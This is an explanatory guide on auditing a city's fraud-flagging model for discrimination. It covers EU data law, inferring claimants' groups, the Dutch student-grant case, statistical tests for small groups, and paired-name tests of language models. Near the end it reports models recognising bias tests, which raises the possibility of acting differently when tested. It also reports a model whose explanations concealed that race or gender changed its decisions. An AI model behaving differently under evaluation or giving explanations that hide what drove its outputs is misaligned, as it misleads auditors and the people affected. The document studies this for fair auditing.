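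Any correction can stop working when the provider retrains the model or the mix of claimants changes. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up small excesses over the accepted margin across periods, so that a slow drift triggers an alarm even if no single month looks bad. He has tested it only on simulated changes. The city can monitor flag rates this way every month, but it can update its false positive rates only as investigators complete the random checks.

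## Testing when group data are missing or groups are small

To compare error rates between groups A and B, the city must know which group each claimant belongs to. Many organisations do not record ethnic origin, religion or disability, and the law restricts them from starting to collect this data. The city must not discriminate by ethnic origin, but it may lack the records to check whether it does. Some groups are also so small that even complete records would not be enough to determine whether the city discriminates against them.

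### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these are data on a person's race or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. Disability will usually count as health data. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that age and gender are not on the list. The city can therefore test for age discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules. Explicit consent is one exception, but a claimant who depends on the city for food money may not feel free to refuse.

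*EU digital laws* explains that Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception allowing these data to be processed where "strictly necessary" to monitor, detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Only providers could use the exception, so the city, as a deployer, could not, even though the higher suspension rate in group B arose in its own offices.

The 2026 Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Union extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

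1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits the reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
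5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

To rely on Article 4a, a deployer must also be looking for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The city's model easily meets this condition. But Article 4a permits deployers to test, and its last sentence rules out any obligation to do so. A city that doesn't want to know whether its model is biased can therefore choose not to collect the data and still comply with the article.

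### Surveys, third parties and surnames

The simplest way to learn people's ethnic origin is to ask them, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the city surveys the 10,000 claimants in its test sample, where the bidder's model flagged 15% of group A and 20% of group B. Only a quarter of the flagged people in group B answer, because they fear how the city will use the information, while half of all other claimants do. Among those who answer, the flag rate is 15% in group A (525 of 3,500) and 11% in group B (150 of 1,350), so the model wrongly appears to flag group A more often.

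The city can see that flagged people answered less often, and could give their answers more weight to compensate. The rates would then be 17.7% and 13.3%, still the wrong way round, because the city does not know which group the people who didn't answer belong to. More people might answer a survey run by the claimants' advice service, or one given to them when they first apply, before anyone has flagged them.

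A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, can hold the group data so that the city never sees them. The city sends a list of claimants with their flags and outcomes, and the office links the list to its own records and returns only totals. The main error comes from failed matches. People who have just arrived or move often are the hardest to link, and they may mostly belong to one group.

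If the city collected claimants' ethnic origin itself and passed it to a university for analysis, it would probably breach the fourth condition, which bans access by other parties. Sending flags to an office that already lawfully holds the group data avoids this problem, because the sensitive data stay there. It is less clear whether a contractor that works on the city's instructions counts as another party, so the city should get legal advice before it hires one.

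Researchers also infer ethnic origin from surnames and addresses. They start with a probability based on the address and adjust it for the surname. In the northern district, 20,000 of 25,000 claimants belong to group B, so the odds that a claimant there belongs to group B are 4 to 1. If a surname is three times as common in group B as in group A, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. For someone with the same surname elsewhere in the city, where 10,000 of 75,000 claimants belong to group B, the probability is 32%. The calculation assumes that each group has the same mix of surnames in every district, and it works badly for people who took a spouse's name or have parents from both groups.

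Inferring people's group membership does not avoid the GDPR either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation are special category data, and the same reasoning probably applies to inferred ethnic origin.

### How wrong guesses distort the result

Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest people in group A and 12.5% in group B. The ratio of these rates is 1.25, which exceeds the city's limit of 1.2. But the city does not know which group each person belongs to, so it infers this with a method that is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, whether or not the model flagged them.

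| | Honest people | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true | 6,300 | 630 | 10.0% |
| Group B, true | 2,400 | 300 | 12.5% |
| Group A, inferred | 6,150 | 627 | 10.2% |
| Group B, inferred | 2,550 | 303 | 11.9% |

With the inferred groups, the ratio is 1.17 and the model passes. Mistakes in inferring claimants' groups, if unrelated to who is flagged, bring the two groups' flag rates closer together, because each inferred group includes some members of the other. If a sample of claimants stated their group, the city could estimate how often the method is wrong and use that to estimate the ratio for the actual groups.

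Mistakes in guessing people's groups can also exaggerate a disparity when they are related to who gets flagged. One bidder's model flags 6% of claimants in the northern district and 2% elsewhere, which comes to 4.7% of group B and 2.3% of group A. If the city counted everyone in the north as group B and everyone else as group A, it would report rates of 6% and 2%, a ratio of 3 instead of about 2. The ratio would be too high because the guess and the model both rely on the address.

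Probabilities work better here than guessing a single group for each claimant. If the city counts each northern claimant as 80% group B and each other claimant as 13% group B, it gets the correct rates of 4.7% and 2.3%. This works only because the model flags both groups at the same rate within each district. If it flagged group B more often within a district, the method would not detect that difference at all.

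### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch education agency, DUO, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to look for students who had only pretended to move out. The algorithm was a set of fixed rules, with no machine learning. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180, with higher scores for younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. Staff worked through the list of students in order of risk and followed written instructions to choose whom to check. Those students then received a home visit.

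Journalists reported that DUO checked students with a migration background strikingly often. DUO had no data on students' migration background, so the early evidence relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC used migration statistics by postcode, but could conclude only that it was uncertain whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

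DUO supplied its records to Statistics Netherlands, which added students' and parents' countries of birth and returned counts for 1,401 groups of students, such as high-risk students whom staff had selected. It rounded each count to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) then compared students of Dutch origin with students of non-European background, meaning those born outside Europe or with a parent who was. The table shows how many times as likely the students of non-European background were to reach each stage.

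| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Students receiving the grant | 248,650 | 50,230 |
| Rated high risk by the algorithm | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selected for a check by staff | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selected, among high-risk students | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selected, among low-risk students | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Selected, among students with unknown risk | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In 2014, students of non-European background made up 22.0% of grant recipients, 36.0% of those rated high risk and 63.2% of those selected. They were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

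Two of the algorithm's three inputs, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies that disadvantaged these students. They made up 63.3% of students in the lowest level of vocational education but 13.2% of university students. They also made up 42.1% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, compared with 11.1% of those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Age favoured them, because they were older on average and the algorithm gave older students fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two inputs.

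The staff's choices then made the disparity much larger. Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause. It found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, and suggests that the instructions may have contributed, for instance by exempting student houses from visits. An assessment of the algorithm alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed most of the disparity.

In 2019, such an assessment might have found no disadvantage. The ratio at the first stage was 0.9 because the algorithm put students in the "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, which was common among students born outside Europe. Children of non-European migrants, most of whose parents had a known address, were still overrepresented among high-risk students, but combining the two groups hid this.

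Of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant in 2014, 86.3% had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checks on the group, but the checks cannot be the whole explanation. About 63% of the students selected had a non-European background, so the group's share of misuse findings would also have been about 63% if visits had found misuse equally often in every group. By the published counts, visits found misuse in about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the others. The difference could reflect more misuse, stronger grounds for the visits or harsher judgement during them, though none of these would justify the visits to students who had done nothing wrong. DUO had also checked random samples of students, but they were too small to help separate these explanations.

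Group-level counts also have errors. Rounding hardly matters for 42,800 high-risk students, but the ratio of 1.0 in the last row of the table is based on about 40 selected students, about 30 of them of non-European background. Because of the rounding, the true non-European share could be between 57% and 97%. The statistics office also chooses the categories. Its data do not identify students whose grandparents migrated, so nobody could check how DUO treated them, and country of birth is not the same as ethnic origin.

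The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination and later announced a €61 million compensation plan. By then the algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students.

Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their program sorts people into clusters by their characteristics, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the outcome varies most. They used 80% of the 2014 data to form the clusters and the rest to test them, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The program produced three clusters, in which the algorithm had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. The official counts suggest that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European background.

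The clusters identified the right students, but any algorithm designed to select people will produce clusters with high and low selection rates. The program cannot determine which of these clusters matter, so someone who knows the population has to recognise that vocational students living near their parents are often the children of migrants.

### The privacy objection

The strongest objection to collecting group data is that a register of claimants' ethnic origin is itself dangerous. A later government could use it to choose whom to investigate, and a leak could not be undone. Europe's data protection authorities raised a related concern in a joint opinion of January 2026. They supported the Omnibus's general aim but insisted that it not lower the protection of personal data, according to Mondaq. They also recommended that sensitive data still be used to detect bias only where strictly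 necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, National Law Review reports.

In the Omnibus, the European Union adopted the counterargument that detecting bias is itself a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. DUO is good evidence for this, because it held no data on its students' origins and the disparity went unnoticed for more than ten years.

DUO is also good evidence for the other side, because the auditors needed only counts from an office that already held the data, not a list of individual students' origins. The first condition in Article 4a also supports this side, since it allows sensitive data only where other data would not be enough. The city therefore starts by asking the statistics office for the number of claimants in each group at every stage, from flags to suspensions and appeals. It asks individuals for their ethnic origin only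 in its random checks, where it needs to link each person's group to the result of the investigation. Answering is voluntary, and the fraud team cannot see the answers.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest people in a small minority. The observed rate is 10%, but another 100 people from the same group might have produced 6 or 15 wrong flags. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One reliable version, the Wilson interval, is:

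(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, so the true rate of wrong flags for this minority could be much lower or much higher than for other claimants. With 1,000 wrong flags among 10,000 people, the interval would run from 9.4% to 10.6%.

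Algorithm Audit did not calculate confidence intervals for the population figures on DUO because the counts covered every student and so described the past without sampling error. The city, however, wants to know how a model will treat future claimants, and even a full year of past claimants is only a sample for that purpose.

Error rates are often calculated from far fewer people than the group contains, because a true positive rate includes only people with violations and a false positive rate only people without them. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, required at least 30 people or records of each kind before it compared error rates. In its hospital data, one comparison of true positive rates by race was still based on just 43 readmissions among 38 patients in one group and 31 among 24 patients in the other. If a model flagged 19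 of 31 such cases, the confidence interval would run from 44% to 76%, and it should be wider because some patients appear more than once.

Before testing, the city can calculate how many people it needs. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

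Distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15% requires *n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 683 honest people in each group. The city randomly investigates 200 people a year in each group, not all of them honest, so this would take about four years. Distinguishing 10% from 12%, where the ratio reaches the city's limit of 1.2, would require about 3,800 honest people in each group and take more than 20 years.

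This conflicts with the duty to delete sensitive data once the retention period ends. The city can deal with the conflict by keeping yearly totals for each group and deleting the individual answers. Each of these checks also puts an honest person through an investigation, so a large random sample of a small minority would burden that minority more than other groups.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

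Suppose that after a year of random checks, the model has wrongly flagged 18 of 180 honest people in group A (10%) and 24 of 160 in group B (15%). A standard test gives a *p*-value of 0.16, meaning that if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 16% of the time. The provider reports "no significant difference" and calls the model fair.

The report is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points in group B's favour to 12 points against it. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, a test of this size would detect the gap only 28% of the time. A provider that wants to find no significant difference therefore has an incentive to test as few people as possible.

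Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. They built artificial patient data with known disparities and counted how often tests on 15 attributes gave significant results. The size of the disparity predicted these counts only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one that the test could have detected. Whether a disparity is reported as significant therefore depends partly on the size of the group.

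An auditor can also miss disparities by choosing a test with low power. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests on the same simulated samples of 500 people, with minorities of 50 to 250. One test kept high power when the minority made up 20% of the sample, while the other had low power at every minority size. The city should therefore ask bidders to report the power of their tests along with the results.

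An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The city decides in advance what difference it can accept, calculates a 90% confidence interval and concludes that the groups are treated equally only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one at each end. For a limit of 1.2, the whole interval for the ratio of group B's rate to group A's must lie between 0.83 and 1.2.

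In the city's large test, the bidder's model wrongly flagged 630 of 6,300 honest people in group A and 240 of 2,400 in group B. The ratio of the two rates is 1, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.13, so the model passes. With the same rates in one year's random checks (18 of 180 and 16 of 160), the interval would be 0.58 to 1.71 and the model would fail, so a small sample no longer helps the provider.

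*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) uses this kind of check on software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. Anterior tested its own product and allowed differences in error rates of up to five percentage points. The differences it found were at most one point, and the intervals stayed within the limit. Anterior explicitly did not treat a lack of statistical significance as proof of fairness, which sets a good precedent. But the result depends on the limit, and a five-point limit would let the city's model wrongly flag 10% of honest people in one group and nearly 15% in the other.

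A verdict is also less stable when the result is close to the limit. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models with different numerical settings and checked whether each still passed or failed a limit of 0.05 on the gap between groups. Of the 17 verdicts where the interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Equivalence verdicts were less stable and changed whether or not the interval contained the limit. The city asks for the intervals themselves so that it can see how close a pass was.

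### Many groups at once

If the city tests all 32 combinations of sex, ethnic group, age band and disability status at the 5% level and the model treats every group alike, it should still expect one or two false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each group's *p*-value must be below 0.05/32, or 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real disparities harder to find. Distinguishing rates of 10% and 15% takes about 1,400 honest people in each group instead of 683.

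The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 2 × 0.05/32, and so on. The city reports every disparity up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the disparities it reports will be false alarms.

The better method depends on how the result will be used. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to read 50 files, but it is more serious if it excludes a bidder. A missed disparity can leave claimants without money for rent. The city tests the few groups that claimants raised concerns about without correcting for multiple testing. For the remaining groups, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to one half of the data, and must confirm any disparity in the other half before it acts against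 a provider.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticises fixed limits such as the four-fifths rule for treating a group of ten people like a group of ten thousand. It proposes an ordinary significance test for differences in selection rates when every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian method for smaller groups. The Bayesian method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates these probabilities with the observed counts and reports the range that contains 95% of the updated probability.

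Even this method requires a minimum group size. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before anyone can show that the system disadvantages it. A group of 35 people with the usual 90% risk of rejection would still all be rejected 2.5% of the time.

The limit is less severe for fraud flags because they are rare. If a model flags 3% of all claimants, a group of ten would have three flags by chance only 0.3% of the time. But having no flags would be weak evidence that the model treats the group equally, because a group of ten flagged at twice the usual rate would still have no flags more than half the time.

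The method of Ferrara and colleagues also replaces the fixed limit with a test of whether the difference is zero. In a very large group, even a difference too small to matter would count as a violation. The city would do better to set a limit on the size of the difference and use the interval to judge whether there are enough data to apply that limit.

### Pooling

When a group is too small to test alone, the city can combine it with others or combine several years of data. Merging groups, such as age bands, puts more people in each, but it can hide the disadvantage the city is looking for, as the combined figures for DUO's non-European students did in 2019. Combining years keeps the groups separate, but it is reliable only if the model and the claimants have not changed much.

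Partial pooling estimates each group's rate from its own data and the overall rate, and gives more weight to the overall rate when the group is small. In a simple version, the estimate is (*f* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*), where *f* is the number of wrong flags, *n* the number of honest people, *m* the overall rate and *k* a constant that is larger when the groups' rates are more alike.

Suppose the model wrongly flagged 6 of 30 honest older women in group B (20%), while the overall rate is 10% and *k* is 60. The pooled estimate is 12 / 90, or 13.3%. With 120 wrong flags among 600 women, it would be 126 / 660, or 19.1%. Across many groups, pooled estimates are more accurate on average than the raw rates and produce fewer false alarms.

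The drawback is that partial pooling assumes a small group resembles the rest unless there is enough data to show otherwise. If older women in group B are wrongly flagged 20% of the time, the method understates the harm to them because the sample includes so few of them. The city reports the raw rate, the pooled rate and the interval together, and treats "too few people to tell" as a separate result from "passed".

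It can still learn something about these women without waiting for more investigations. The model scores all 3,000 of them, so the statistics office could link those scores to its records and count how many of the women are flagged. That would not show how often the model is wrong. The claimants' advice service can also ask some of the flagged women what happened next.

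## Systems built on general-purpose models

The product that reads caseworkers' notes depends on a language component from another company. Suppose this component is a large language model. The bidder's software sends it each note with a written instruction (a prompt). The language model returns a rating from 1 to 5 for how consistent the claimant's account is, and the fraud model uses that rating as a feature. The language model also writes a summary for caseworkers.

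Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Many companies use the same model for different tasks, so the AI Act calls such models general-purpose. Neither the city nor the bidder trained this model or can inspect its training data.

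### What remains of each check

The language model should be on the list of dependencies that UNESCO asks for. UNESCO encourages teams to start from this list when they fill in the tables that rate harms. The list is of little use without that step, because a risk such as "may reproduce biases in its training data" applies to every language model. The city therefore restates the risk as a harm to someone. The model could rate accounts from group B as less consistent because caseworkers took them down through an interpreter. The city can test for that even though it cannot see the training data.

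| Check | For the language model | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| Group shares, record counts and missing values | Impossible without the data | Compare the quality of the ratings across languages and kinds of note |
| Comparison of training and live records | Impossible without the data | Test on recent notes |
| Label audit | Impossible for the answers that people rated in training | Have two reviewers rate a sample of notes, and compare their ratings with the model's in each group |
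| Proxy test | Possible, because the city holds the notes | Measure how well the notes alone reveal a claimant's group |
| Error rates by group | Possible for the whole product | Use the random checks |
| Paired tests | Possible and cheap | Change the names in the notes |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for dividing this work. Each organisation takes on the assessments for which it has enough information, access or ability, or much more than the others in the chain. The developer would therefore examine the training data, the bidder would test the prompt and the use of the ratings, and the city would check what happens to claimants. The rule is sensible but hard for the city to enforce, because its contract is with the bidder and the developer may not know that anyone uses its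 model to look for benefit fraud.

### Summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office's template has three parts. The provider first gives general information about itself, the model and the types of data. It then lists its data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, data from users, and synthetic data generated by other models. Finally, it describes how it respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content.

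Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether each answer was clear and complete. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The scores are for the documents rather than the data, so a provider could get full marks for clearly describing a dataset that contained hardly any text in group B's language.

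The summaries are too coarse to show whether training data is representative. They are mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, so providers list sources and do not count records by demographic group. The most useful entry for the city's purposes is in the summary for Bielik, a Polish model. Its provider used an optional comments field to describe the data's regional and linguistic character, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A buyer learns that the training data includes some text in those languages, but not whether it includes enough. Bielik is also a modified version of a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. Even a complete summary for a modified model may cover only the last stage of training.

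System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, reveal little more about the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a mix of public internet content, public and private datasets and synthetic data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information. Neither description gives the share of any language, region or group.

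### Which population should web text represent?

It is unclear what a general-purpose model's training data should represent, so even full access to the data would not show whether it is representative. In the city's claim file, each record concerns one claimant, and the claimants are the reference population. A web page, by contrast, has an author, readers and perhaps people it describes, who may all belong to different groups. For example, thousands of news reports about crime in the northern district would add text about group B but none by its members.

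Mihalcea and colleagues ask which humans a "human-centred" AI system is centred on, and consider both the people who develop it and the people who use it or are affected by it. A general-purpose model affects people in too many places for the second group to define a single target population. Roughly 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in English, but fewer than one person in five speaks it. English is therefore overrepresented relative to the world's population, but it may be underrepresented relative to the customers of an American bank.

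Suppose group B's language makes up 0.2% of the training text, and its speakers are 0.5% of the world's population and 25% of the city's claimants. The representation ratio is 0.4 relative to the world's population and 0.008 relative to the city's claimants. No developer could raise the language's share to 25% for one city without making the model worse for nearly everyone else.

The useful question is therefore whether the model was trained on enough text in the language to do this task well. The city can answer that from the model's output. Anthropic warns that "output quality varies by language". *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) offers a design for such a test. It had models rate a newly hired candidate on 100 statements, using the same instructions in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese and changing only the candidate's stated sex. The city could have a translator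 put the same notes into both of its main languages, then compare the model's ratings.

### What happens when only the name changes

A paired test changes a protected attribute and keeps the rest of a case the same. These tests suit language models well because a tester can run thousands of cases in a day. Researchers have used them mostly to study hiring.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white, and the model answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, a field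 experiment that sent 83,000 applications to real employers found a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names.

These averages understate how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. By the published figures, only the Black applicant got the interview in about 9% of pairs, and only the white applicant in about 6%. Most of these differences cancel out in the average. But an interview gained by one applicant doesn't compensate another who lost one because of a name, so a buyer should ask for both counts.

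In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, for two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same education, skills and work history. Each model played two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version.

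However, the versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the male résumés and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a further test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues measured the two effects separately in four of the models. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. A caseworker who describes men and women differently could therefore affect the ratings even if the language model ignored names.

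Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less evidence of ethnic discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. On a five-point scale, job applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any ethnic difference in the rankings.

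The three results are compatible because they concern different models and outputs. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, while those in the salary study gave higher estimates for men. A bidder that cites one favourable study therefore shows little about how its own product rates claims.

### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most of these tests use short, plain prompts, but a company that installs a language model adds details about itself and the task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how such details affect discrimination. They used information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had racial gaps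 in interview rates of less than about two percentage points.

They then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

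Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Their reasoning did not help detect the gap. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either. The city should therefore not treat a sensible-sounding summary as evidence that the accompanying rating is fair.

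Leaving out the names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés, open models favoured candidates from historically Black universities. They reduced the bias by finding the model's internal patterns that corresponded to race and gender and setting them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept gaps below 2.5 points but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a bidder could use it on an open model but not on one it accesses as a paid online service.

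Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their reassuring result does not refute this. Newer models may perform better with realistic prompts, but a buyer would have to test that.

### Bias tests in system cards

The laboratories' own tests mostly cover other situations. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In its earlier card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model responds to prompts about bias and integrity much as its predecessors did.

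The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. One describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. In half the questions, the text doesn't include the answer, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandfather in that case is relying on a stereotype. In the other half, the text gives the answer.

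OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation. It tests first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot, for example whether answers change with the user's name. The study behind it, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models, mainly in English and with common US names. The users of the city's product are caseworkers, so even a perfect result would not show how the model treats claimants. None of the tests named in these cards measures how a model rates people in a case file.

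### Why a good result may not carry over

A model may behave differently when a test looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When the candidates had identical applications but different names, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all such candidates equally, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models were concealing bias. The informative comparisons came from disguised lists, in which applications varied in quality and each ethnic group appeared equally often at each quality level and position. Models spontaneously called these a fairness test only 2% of the time.

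Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. A model that answered "can't tell" to every benchmark question would get the ambiguous half right and the other half wrong. In deployment, the effect of a refusal depends on what the deployer does next. Suppose the language model declines to rate 2% of notes from group A and 10% from group B, because more of group B's notes mention migration. It rates 5% of the remaining notes in each group as suspicious, and the software sends both suspicious and unrated claims to an investigator. Of every 1,000 claimants, 69 in group A and 145 in group B face a check, although the ratings show no difference between the groups.

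Results can also vary with wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some open models to favour non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" had the opposite effect. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect when they paraphrased the instructions in two ways. Their data first appeared to show a large effect of 0.32 points, but it disappeared when they compared names on the same applications. Some other reports of sensitivity to wording may also come from comparing names across different applications.

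The measured bias can also depend on which signal indicates a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions of a person. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), both the size and the direction of the bias varied with the signal across 14.8 million prompts. A model may also fail to recognise the group from the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of résumés, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. If a model did not recognise a group, finding no gap for that group would be weak evidence that the model does not discriminate against it.

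### Testing the product on its own task

These problems are good reasons to distrust a general benchmark, but most of them have a practical answer, which is to test the finished product on the work it will do. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) did this for recruitment by comparing several language models with a hiring model already in commercial use, on real résumés. The city's version has seven steps:

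1. Record the exact version of the language model, the full prompt and all settings, and use them unchanged.
2. Take real notes from past claims, including badly written ones, and make paired copies. Change the name in one set and another signal, such as a mention of an interpreter, in a second set.
3. Run some identical copies twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A gap between groups has to exceed this variation to mean anything.
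4. Plant a known gap, for example by lowering every tenth rating in one group by a point, and check that the analysis finds it.
5. Count refusals and unusable answers as results, and follow what the software does with them.
6. Compare the fraud model's final flags as well as the ratings, since a small difference in ratings may change many flags or none.
7. Use the random checks to compare error rates between groups.

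The summaries for caseworkers need a separate test. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined summaries of artificial résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, using 320 first names from eight combinations of race and gender. Using many names keeps one unusual name from determining the result. The city can show caseworkers the paired summaries without the names that produced them and ask which claimant they would investigate.

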